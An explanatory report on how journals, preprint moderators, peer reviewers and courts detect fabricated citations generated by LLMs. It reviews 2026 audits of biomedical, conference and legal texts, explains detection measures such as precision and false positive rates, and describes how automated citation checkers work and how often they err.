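# Can gatekeepers keep up with machine-generated fabrication? Detection in peer review, publishing and courts

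## What gatekeepers check, and how to measure what they catch

Gatekeepers are the people and institutions that decide whether to accept a text or an exhibit: journal editors, peer reviewers, moderators of online archives, publishers, judges and their clerks. Part of their job is to keep out fabrication, which is content presented as fact or evidence although it corresponds to nothing real. The word covers honest accidents as well as fraud. People invented papers and documents long before computers, but doing it well took time and some knowledge of the field. Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have removed most of the need for either.

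The best-studied kind of machine-generated fabrication is the fabricated citation, a reference to a paper, court decision or quotation that does not exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain that a model answering from its training alone, without looking anything up, combines words that tend to occur together in a field, such as the names of real authors, a likely title and a prestigious venue. The result has the exact form of a reference. If parts of it come from real publications, it is called a chimeric citation. *Nature* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across one whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The citation gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (the identifier that publishers and archives assign to a document) did not lead to his preprint.

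Whether anyone notices such a thing depends on who looks at the text on its way in, and what they look for.

### A manuscript's path

Many papers first appear as preprints on servers such as arXiv and bioRxiv, which make them public before peer review. Moderators at arXiv use automated screening to help them reject some submissions. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that this moderation was not designed to audit reference lists systematically.

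The authors then submit to a journal, and medical journals ask for a good deal of paperwork. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026), guidance from an international committee of medical editors, lists permissions for reused material and, at some journals, a checklist such as CONSORT, which covers reports of randomised trials. Authors fill in the checklist themselves, so it is their own account of what they did.

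An editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it without full review (desk rejection). Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, described her journals' checks in an interview with a Chinese business reporter, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026). Software screens each submission for duplicated content and for references it cannot confirm in existing databases. Editors later run further checks and look up any reference that seems doubtful. They reject a paper if they find inappropriate hallucinated citations, even if they had already accepted it. Kleinert also said that current tools cannot reliably recognise the most realistic fabrications, and that authors are ultimately responsible for their references.

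Manuscripts that survive go to peer reviewers, outside experts who are usually unpaid. How thoroughly they check varies enormously. In an essay available online as CrossFit's *Peer Review*, Richard Smith, a former editor of the medical journal *BMJ*, describes one reviewer who glances at the paper and finds it all right, and another who asks for the raw data, repeats the analyses and checks every reference. The second kind seems to be rare. Of 30 reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, and the true figures could be worse because people tend to overstate their diligence. This is understandable, since a paper may have 30 to 50 references, and reviewers would have to look up each one on top of judging the method and the argument. Reviewers also generally don't see the data behind a paper,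 which is why, according to HowStuffWorks, they are much more likely to spot plagiarism than falsified results.

So a journal can publish a paper while taking on trust that the experiment happened, that the data are what the authors say, and that the cited works exist and support the sentences that cite them. After publication, the journal can still correct or retract (formally withdraw) the paper, but someone has to notice the problem and the journal has to act. In November 2025 a Springer Nature title, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, published a paper citing a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. The journal had still not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

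### A brief's path

A legal brief is a written argument to a court, and it relies on earlier decisions much as a paper relies on earlier research. In US federal courts, *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This is the first check on a brief, and the person responsible for it wants the brief to succeed. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about what the signature means.

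The clerk of the court, who runs the filing office, does little gatekeeping. Under the federal rule that EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, reproduces on its site, the clerk may not refuse a paper merely because it is in the wrong form, let alone investigate its citations. Unlike journals, courts accept nearly everything submitted, and a judge then decides whether to rely on it.

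Opposing counsel has a motive to check citations that peer reviewers lack, because their client gains if the brief fails, but they still skip many of them. The law professor Eugene Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) that a lawyer will read the decisions the other side's argument depends on. Many other citations support points nobody disputes, and tracking them down costs the client money, as does making sure that an apparent fake is not just a typo. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which the defendant found fictitious citations and asked for sanctions, and the court made the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms pay. In the Minnesota case *Nuvola v. Wright*, by contrast, opposing counsel admitted to not having reviewed the other side's cases. Judge Laurie Miller discovered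 the fakes only after the hearing, when looking up the key decisions to read them, and complained that the court should not be left as "the last line of defense".

Judge Guido Calabresi told the legal writer Bryan Garner that his law clerks, the junior lawyers in his chambers, begin with the citations. They grade each authority on whether the lawyers quoted it accurately and whether it supports their claim, before he turns to the argument. Other chambers may not work this way. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported that two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew their own opinions that contained made-up citations after people working in their chambers had used generative AI.

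### Careless and deliberate fabrication

Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University who works on medical AI, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He checked the references because he knew that such tools invent things, but the chatbot had added a fake one that he missed until a journal editor questioned it. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that this was why he went on to lead a large audit of biomedical citations. This is an example of careless fabrication, in which an author uses a model's output without verifying all of it and is deceived along with the reader. The term is a little harsh in this case, since Topaz had checked the references.

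In deliberate fabrication, someone knows the material is fake. For example, a paper mill (a business that sells fake or low-quality papers, or authorship on them) invents a study because a customer will pay for it, or a litigant forges a recording to win a case.

A single fabricated citation does not reveal whether it came from a careless author or a paper mill. For this reason the publisher PLOS does not automatically treat one as misconduct. Its head of publication ethics, Renee Hoch, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that misconduct by definition involves intent, and that the author's institution has to judge it. Patterns across many papers are more informative. Zhao and colleagues found that the growth in non-existent references came mostly from papers in which they were a small fraction of the list,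 which looks like ordinary authors failing to check. Topaz described 11 papers that one journal published within a year, with the same two names recurring among the authors and 15 fabricated citations spread over unrelated fields. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for that pattern, but the pattern does not prove that a mill was involved.

Careless authors and paper mills call for different defences. A careless author isn't trying to deceive the journal, so looking up the references at submission will expose many of the fakes, and the journal can send the paper back for repair. A reminder or a free checking tool may prevent the problem altogether. A paper mill can run the same lookup before it submits and replace whatever fails with real references. The fabrication is then in the data or the images, and there is no index of experiments that really took place. Against paper mills, gatekeepers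 need evidence that is hard to fake, such as raw data, original files or a witness whom the other side can question, along with penalties that make the attempt not worth the risk.

### Five measures

To compare defences, we need to know what share of fabrications each one catches and how often it wrongly flags genuine work. Suppose a journal runs 10,000 citations through a checker, and 100 of them are fabricated. The checker flags 90 of the fabricated ones and, by mistake, 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones.

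| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are fabricated | 100 of 10,000 = 1% |
| Detection rate | Share of fabricated items that the check catches | 90 of 100 = 90% |
| Pass-through rate | Share of fabricated items that get past (one minus the detection rate) | 10 of 100 = 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of genuine items that the check wrongly flags | 99 of 9,900 = 1% |
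| Precision | Share of flagged items that are fabricated | 90 of 189 = 48% |

Precision follows from three of the others. With *P* for prevalence, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false positive rate,

precision = (*P* × *D*) / (*P* × *D* + (1 − *P*) × *F*).

The first product is the share of all items that are fake and flagged, and the second is the share that are genuine but flagged. In the example, more than half of the flagged citations are genuine, even though the checker sounds excellent. Precision depends far more on *F* than on *D* because genuine items outnumber fakes 99 to 1. Catching every fake would raise precision only to 50%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 65%. Accuracy alone is not a useful measure here, since a checker that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these citations.

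Real prevalence can be much lower than 1%. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations from 56,381 computer science conference papers through their own checker, which flagged 2,530. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid. Precision was therefore 29%, even though the checker wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand valid citations. Precision for strict fabrication was lower still, because well over a hundred of the 739 citations were to real works, with garbled details.

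In the same audit, about 0.03% of all citations were invalid, but 1.07% of the papers contained at least one, so it matters whether a reported percentage is of citations or of papers.

### Estimating what nobody caught

A detection rate is the share of all fakes that are caught, so calculating it requires an estimate of how many were missed. Lists of exposed cases include only those that were caught. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases, drawn from a public database, in which lawyers had filed material with errors suspected or shown to come from AI. Opposing counsel or the court had spotted the problem in every case. If the number of such cases doubles, lawyers may be filing more fakes, or opponents and judges may be catching a larger share of them. The list alone also can't show why solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers accounted for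 90% of the firms involved. They may make more of these mistakes, large firms may catch theirs before filing, or opponents and judges may examine small firms' briefs with more suspicion.

Researchers have four ways round the problem, and none of them is complete.

The most direct way to measure what a checker catches is to plant fakes. If the experimenter inserts 100 and the checker finds 80, the detection rate is 80%. The share of genuine items wrongly flagged is the false positive rate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, put errors into excerpts of real appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, which are old enough to be largely free of AI text. An AI agent built on GPT-5, a model since superseded, caught all of the non-existent cases but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the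 official page numbers. The same method works on people. In an old *BMJ* experiment that HowStuffWorks describes, 221 reviewers read a paper containing deliberate errors; the median reviewer found two, and 16% found none. Planted fakes may be easier or harder to catch than those in circulation, however, and people who know about a test may read more carefully than usual. The experimenter also chooses the prevalence of fakes, so precision in the test is a poor guide to precision in an editor's office.

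A later audit of accepted work looks instead for fabrications in real submissions, as Xu and colleagues did with conference papers. Any fabrication the audit confirms got past the reviewers. But rejected manuscripts normally stay private, so we can't tell how many fakes the reviewers stopped, and the audit gives a count of misses rather than a miss rate. Auditors also miss fabrications. Xu and colleagues' checker compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass.

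Comparing references with those from before LLMs makes it possible to estimate how many are hallucinated without judging each one. Some references have always failed to match any database because of odd formatting, obscure sources or copied mistakes. One wrong title for a real machine learning paper appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it. Zhao and colleagues used the share of unmatched references up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as hallucination. On arXiv, the excess had reached 0.39% of references by August 2025. Consistent errors in the matching software cancel out, which is very useful when checking 111 million references. The method estimates prevalence, but an editor can't use it to identify a fake reference or determine whether anyone meant to deceive. It also assumes that the baseline would have stayed level without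 LLMs. If authors had begun citing more unindexed material for some other reason, the method would count that as hallucination too.

One way to measure a real gate's pass-through rate is to trace items from one gate to the next. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published. They estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The figure covers only preprints that made it into a journal, so it excludes any fakes that journals stopped by rejecting a paper. Some authors will have found and removed fakes on their own, though, which may make the journals' checks look more effective than they were.

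For arXiv, the team also had rarer data, 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected, so it could estimate what share of the invented references was in rejected manuscripts and what share was in accepted ones. But moderators can reject a paper because it is poor, and so keep out its invented references without noticing them.

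## How many fabricated citations get past moderators and reviewers

Editors and moderators keep no count of the fabricated citations they miss, so researchers have had to search public papers for them. Several teams did this in 2026, and their estimates for the same archive can differ by a factor of about 20, mostly because they could check different kinds of references and defined fabrication differently.

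### The excess since ChatGPT

In the largest audit, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of untraceable references has risen above its pre-LLM level. They used four collections: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. PubMed Central is the most informative of the four because its articles had already been through peer review. The team excluded its preprints and randomly sampled a tenth of the remaining articles.

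Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, give the steps of the matching:

1. Software extracts each reference and picks out the title. References without a title, 18.2% of the total, drop out here.
2. The software looks for the title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic papers. It accepts small differences, such as up to three wrong characters or a missing subtitle. This step matches 95.1% of references.
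3. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, removes items that are not academic works, such as news articles and policy documents. That leaves 2.33% unmatched.
4. The model reads the remaining references again, in case the software had mistaken something else (the name of the journal, say) for the title. A second search brings the unmatched share down to 1.54%.
5. The last search is in Google Scholar. A reference passes if the paper itself is there, or if at least three other records mention it.

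The remaining references are unmatched, but not necessarily fake. For each month, the team estimated how much more likely a reference was to be unmatched than in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The comparison holds constant the mix of journals and conferences that authors cite, so a shift towards obscure journals should not be counted as hallucination. The team then multiplied the excess probability by the number of references to estimate how many were hallucinated.

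| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of hallucinated references, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total because it is much bigger. The team estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in the whole of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December, so the last four months are a projection.

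The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Rates were higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in papers by small teams. Senior authors on the affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. These patterns fit the explanation that people in a hurry or new to a field accept references suggested by a model, but the patterns can't show where any particular reference came from.

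These shares are small compared with the share of references that models invent. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references, the models invented between 14% and 95% of those they gave. Authors must be catching most of the fakes themselves, or finding most of their references without a model.

### The count in *The Lancet*

Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz's team tried to identify individual fakes instead of estimating an excess. The team took 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, dating from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Of their 125.6 million references, it could check the 97.1 million that had an identifier pointing to a database record. An automated system compared each citation with that record and, if they did not match, searched for the cited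 title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a mismatch as an ordinary error if the search found the cited work, and as a fabrication if it did not.

The study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch printed 4,406, but a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, which employs one of the researchers, confirms 4,046. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fake. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors and guideline writers use reviews in place of the original studies.

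Topaz's team found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues estimated. In the last quarter of 2025, the team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers. By a rough calculation, that is 0.013% of the references it could check, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for that month alone is twice the number Topaz's team found in three years.

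Part of the explanation is that Topaz's team could not check 28.5 million references that had no identifier. Fakes are probably much more common among those, since a nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own. The team also estimated how many of its flags were correct but not how many fakes it missed. For both reasons, the *Lancet* count is best treated as a minimum. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about the method, which the team had validated on 500 records.

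Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high, because faulty matching can make genuine references look fake. İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) is an extreme case. It withdraws an earlier finding that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs were untraceable. The first version took references from PDFs, and its software often joined an identifier to the text next to it, so the search failed. İlter then used the papers' source files, checked the doubtful cases by hand with help from an AI assistant, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. None of the supposed phantoms from the first version that İlter could trace was among the 13.

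Zhao and colleagues' baseline protects their estimates from most such errors. But İlter's rate of 0.14% is only about a third of their rate for arXiv, even though one would expect survey papers about LLMs to have more hallucinated references than average. 11 of the 13 fake references in İlter's sample came from two papers, so a slightly different sample of 50 could have given quite a different rate. Zhao and colleagues' figures are probably still the better guide to the total, but they could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

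### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated references in arXiv submissions get past moderation. The other 21.2% are stopped mostly because moderators reject the papers for other reasons. In August 2025 the hallucination rate was 2.2% in rejected manuscripts and 0.39% in accepted ones, which is a ratio of 5.6, although the paper reports 4.5. The team used different software to extract references from the rejected manuscripts, and a badly extracted title can look like a fake. If this inflated the rate for rejected papers, more than 78.8% got through.

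Among the bioRxiv preprints that the team could compare with their published versions, 85.3% of hallucinated references remained in the journal version. The team began with 9,245 preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of them had come out in a journal or conference proceedings, but the team could compare the two versions only for the 2,241 in the open part of PubMed Central.

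That leaves 5,253 preprints that had not appeared anywhere else. Journals may have rejected some of them, while others were still under review or had never gone to a journal. In the best case for journals, they rejected all 5,253. About 37% of the fakes would then have got through, assuming that each preprint contained about the same number of fakes and that the published ones kept 85.3% of theirs. So the pass-through rate could be anywhere from 37% to 85%. It is probably nearer 85%, because hallucinated references are concentrated in recent preprints, many of which journals would not have had time to publish, and because authors often try another journal after a rejection.

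The team also could not tell which of the unmatched references were fake, so it gave each one a probability of being hallucinated,

*p* = *ε* / (*ε* + *u*),

where *ε* is the excess rate in that quarter and *u* is the unmatched rate just before ChatGPT. If the two are equal, for example, each unmatched reference has a 50% chance of being a hallucination. A regression then estimated how often hallucinations survived into the journal version, as distinct from ordinary errors. The 85.3% is therefore the output of a model, and nobody has a list of known fakes of which 85.3% survived.

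The other 14.7% may also overstate the clean-up, because the team matched citations across the two versions by title. If an author replaced one fake title with another, the first would count as removed.

### Accepted conference papers

Computer science conferences are useful for auditing citations because they publish thousands of papers a year and many of their reviewers work on language models. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing, including their workshops. They picked out citations that mentioned arXiv or one of the ACL venues and searched for the titles in four databases. This left 4,104 suspicious citations in 2,950 papers. They checked these citations by hand, stopping at the first fake in each paper.

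They found 295 papers with a fabricated citation, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest conference they covered, 3.7% of papers had one. Most of the suspicious citations were genuine. Of the papers with only one suspicious citation, 5% contained a fake, compared with 77% of those with four or more, because software occasionally misreads a title but rarely does so four times in the same paper.

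Sakai and colleagues also found some evidence that reviewers stop some of these papers. Some authors let the conferences' shared review system make their submissions public. In the February 2025 round, which fed into ACL 2025, 30% of the public submissions contained a suspicious citation, compared with 18% of the papers at ACL 2025. The evidence is weak because most suspicious citations are real, only about 16% of submissions were public, and reviewers may have rejected these papers for other faults.

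The best-known conference audit came from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 hallucinated citations that the company's staff had confirmed by hand. They appeared in 51 or 53 papers (the page gives both numbers), about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper. A month earlier, the company had found more than 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference.

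GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding a problem that its product solves, but it published all 100 citations with notes on what was wrong, so anyone can check them. One team responded by supplying the reference it had meant to cite, which had a different title and mostly different authors.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by type. Sixty-six were entirely invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, for example by attributing a real paper to the wrong authors. Four used a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would see a real article and might look no further. Two were unfilled templates, with "Firstname Lastname" as the author. Ansari also reports that every citation combined more than one kind of error, but this was close to inevitable because the method gave each citation a primary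 and a secondary category.

The templates suggest that some reviewers pay little attention to reference lists, because it takes no expertise or search to see that "Firstname Lastname" is not a person. Yet Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the conference had told reviewers that year to flag hallucinations. We don't know how many they flagged, because the scan did not include papers that NeurIPS rejected.

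The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had wrong references because of LLMs, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author, it suggested, might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That explanation fits many of the 27 mixed cases, where the citation is probably based on a real paper, but it fits the 66 complete inventions less well. Even a paper with an invented reference can contain a sound proof or experiment if the reference only supports a sentence of background. In a review article, however, the references are the data. The integrity researchers Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik also distinguish citations that a paper's conclusions depend on from those that don't affect the conclusions.

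A later audit found a much higher figure for the same conference. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) counted a citation only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, ignoring wrong years, wrong venues and minor variations in names. By this seemingly strict standard, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at USENIX Security 2025, a computer security conference, contained at least two likely hallucinated references. Xu and colleagues, who compared only titles, had found just 11 with any invalid citation across six years of USENIX papers.

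Checking authors as well as titles would explain some of this gap. But the higher figure counts likely hallucinations, and some of those may be genuine references. In a small test, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) found that the tool used in this audit wrongly flagged about half of the genuine references. The audit used a narrower definition than the test, so its error rate should be lower, though it is unclear by how much.

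In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them from the SIGCSE TS 2026 conference.

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | Open-access biomedical papers, early 2026 | Reference with an identifier whose title is in no database | 0.36% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Citation confirmed by hand as a probable AI error | About 1% |
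| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Untraceable or badly wrong title | 1.61% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026 | Fabricated details, confirmed by hand | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | No such paper, or at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | At least two likely references to non-existent works or with largely wrong authors | About 5% |

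Not all of these citations come from language models. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid citation in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. About half of the 2025 figure may therefore reflect the same ordinary sloppiness as in earlier years. Sakai and colleagues found a much steeper rise, from 0.28% to 2.59% in a single year. The problem grew quickly in 2025 in every audit that covers several years, and reviewers were still missing fakes in 2026. According to Badalova and Mayr, ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks.

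### Why prestige is only partial protection

Fabricated citations appear in journals across most of the range of scientific impact. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by impact and found a markedly lower hallucination rate in the top group and a markedly higher one in the bottom group. Across the eight groups in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend, so a journal well above average did not reliably have a lower rate than one well below it.

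Topaz's team likewise found that one publisher had more than 14 times the fabrication rate of the most selective journals. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fakes were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers. But his sample contained only open-access papers, so it can't show whether subscription journals have a lower rate.

This pattern probably arises because reviewers at selective journals and conferences look for an original idea and convincing results, and a paper can have both even if some of its references do not exist. Ansari reports that reviewers gave scores of 8 out of 10 to some ICLR submissions with hallucinated citations. Russinovich and colleagues found likely hallucinations even in award-winning papers. The very best journals may do better because they have staff who check references, or because their authors are more experienced and work in larger teams.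 Zhao and colleagues' data do not separate these explanations.

The number of submissions makes fabricated citations harder to catch at big conferences. NeurIPS received 12,343 submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025. Sakai and colleagues point out that reviewers often have to judge papers on unfamiliar topics in a few weeks, and only someone who knows the literature well is likely to notice that a plausible title doesn't belong to a real paper.

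### Fakes in the databases

A fabricated citation can begin to look real once the paper containing it is public. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of those works. An author who searches for the fake title then finds an entry for it, perhaps with a "cite" button that supplies a formatted reference. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 73% of researchers said they mostly used that button to prepare references, and 42% of authors admitted to pasting in references without checking them.

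Sakai and colleagues give the example of a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, but at least two papers cite it. Whoever cited it second may never have used a language model. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that a fabricated citation does not prove AI use, and that authors should take references from the original publisher.

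One of the fake NeurIPS citations was probably carried over from an earlier draft of the same paper. Ansari found the citation in an earlier preprint and suggested that a model had learned it from its training data. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA and appear to be versions of the same work.

Zhao and colleagues report that the number of Google Scholar entries with no real publication behind them has grown steeply since 2024. This weakens any check that relies on finding a title somewhere. The last step of their own check accepts a reference if three records mention it. They chose three so that a fake would not pass merely because of the paper that cites it, but a fake that enough authors have copied would still pass, and their estimate would miss it. Deleting the entries would not help for long if the papers that created them stayed unchanged, and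 publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers that Topaz's team identified. Future models may also be trained on these papers and learn to treat the fake references as real.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

All these audits check whether a cited work exists. A citation to a real work can still mislead if the citing sentence misrepresents what the work says. Zhao and colleagues call such errors more prevalent and harder to detect than invented titles, though they give no rate for them. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that *The Lancet*'s audit had picked "low-hanging fruit", and that inaccurate or biased citations to real work were the bigger problem.

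People were citing papers they had not read long before LLMs, and a model that suggests real papers makes this easier. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 17% of AI users admitted citing AI-suggested papers they had not read. In Zhao and colleagues' data, hallucinated references tend to credit authors who are already prominent, and so do the genuine references in the same papers. This is indirect evidence that a model chose many of the genuine ones too. Nobody knows how many of the genuine references support the claims they are cited for.

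Checking whether a paper supports a claim also takes much more work than checking whether the paper exists. A title search takes seconds and usually gives a yes-or-no answer. To check support, someone has to get the full text, find the relevant passage and decide whether it is strong enough to back the claim, and two experts may disagree. Better search tools could make the remaining errors harder to spot. If a model looks up every reference before suggesting it, invented titles will disappear, and reviewers will lose the easiest sign that an author never read the sources.

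## How automated citation checkers work and how often they are wrong

A citation checker looks up the references in a manuscript and flags the ones it cannot confirm. Most reviewers skip this check. Badalova and Mayr point out that AI-text detectors such as Pangram are no substitute, because they don't check whether a cited paper exists.

Anyone can look up one reference in a few minutes, but an automated checker has to look up thousands, in dozens of formats, using databases with their own gaps and errors. Nearly all references are real, so most of the checker's mistakes are false alarms.

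### From PDF to verdict

The checker must first find the reference list and split it into separate references. A PDF stores the positions of characters on a page, so the software has to work out where words and references begin and end. Spaces disappear, words hyphenated across lines stay split, and a piece of a table can end up in the list. Xu and colleagues used GROBID, a common program for this task, and passed a reference to a language model if GROBID's reading of it matched nothing. Language models handle messy lists better but can also introduce errors. Russinovich warns in the documentation for *RefChecker*, a free checker, that GPT-4o may hallucinate DOIs at this stage, which could make a genuine reference look fake.

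The checker then divides each reference into title, authors, year, journal or conference, and identifier. Citation styles put these in different orders, and some omit the title.

If the reference has a DOI or an arXiv number, the checker follows it and compares the registered title with the cited one. A mismatch is suspicious but proves little. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* describes one reference to a paper that doesn't seem to exist, with a DOI that leads to a completely different article, and another to a real clinical trial, with an invalid DOI. Some identifiers fail through no fault of the author. İlter found that ACM, a large computing publisher, displays some that look like DOIs but were never registered.

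The checker then searches for the title. Crossref holds the records that publishers submit when they register DOIs, while OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar gather records from many sources. None is complete, and theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often missing. The free searches also work by keyword, so a typo in a distinctive word can hide a real paper. For example, the developer's notes for *MCP Refchecker*, an add-on to RefChecker, say that searching for "Atention Is All You Need" won't find the famous paper "Attention Is All You Need".

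When the search returns something, the checker has to decide whether it is the same work. Most checkers allow for small differences. A common method counts the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other (the Levenshtein distance) and converts the count into a score:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer title).

A 60-character title with six edits scores 0.9, the threshold Xu and colleagues chose. In their data, 0.4% of citations to real papers scored 0.9 or less. If 0.3% of references are fake, a 0.4% false positive rate produces more false alarms than there are fakes. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms but let through more fakes whose titles closely resemble real ones.

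A checker can also compare author names, which exposes a real title with invented authors but depends on accurate records. *Testing Our Foundations*, the computing education audit, examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match ACM's records. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the printed paper but wrong in ACM's stored copy, where, for example, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

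Finally, the checker passes unresolved cases to a web search or a person. RefChecker does this if it can't find the reference in three databases, if a link fails, if an identifier leads to another paper, or if the reference lists at least three authors and fewer than 60% of them match. A wrong year alone doesn't trigger this step. A language model then searches the web for the exact title, authors and venue, and rates fabrication as likely, uncertain or unlikely. The search can find a thesis that the databases lack, but it can also find other papers that cite the same fabricated reference.

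### Five tools and 104 references

Badalova and Mayr tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and judged 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references caught | Problematic references missed | Good references flagged | Good references accepted | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 35 | 97% | 51% |
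| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 37 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 43 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 18 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 51 | 55% | 28% |

HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags were useless in this test. RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged about half of the good ones.

RefChecker's precision in the test was 47%, but only because a third of the references were problematic. A more realistic set of 10,000 references might include 30 fakes (0.3%). At the same rates, RefChecker would catch 29 of them but also flag 5,055 of the 9,970 genuine references. An editor would have to check about 5,080 flags, of which only one in 175 would be correct. The other four tools would do no better than one in 150.

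These figures are probably too pessimistic. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document, so a single badly read PDF could have changed the results a lot. "Problematic" covered wrong details as well as invented works, and RefChecker reports many small discrepancies by design. The sample output in its documentation lists 55 errors for "Attention Is All You Need", including one for calling a cited author Minh-Thang Luong instead of Thang Luong. Badalova and Mayr's counts don't show how many of the 36 good references would have received the final verdict of "likely" fabricated.

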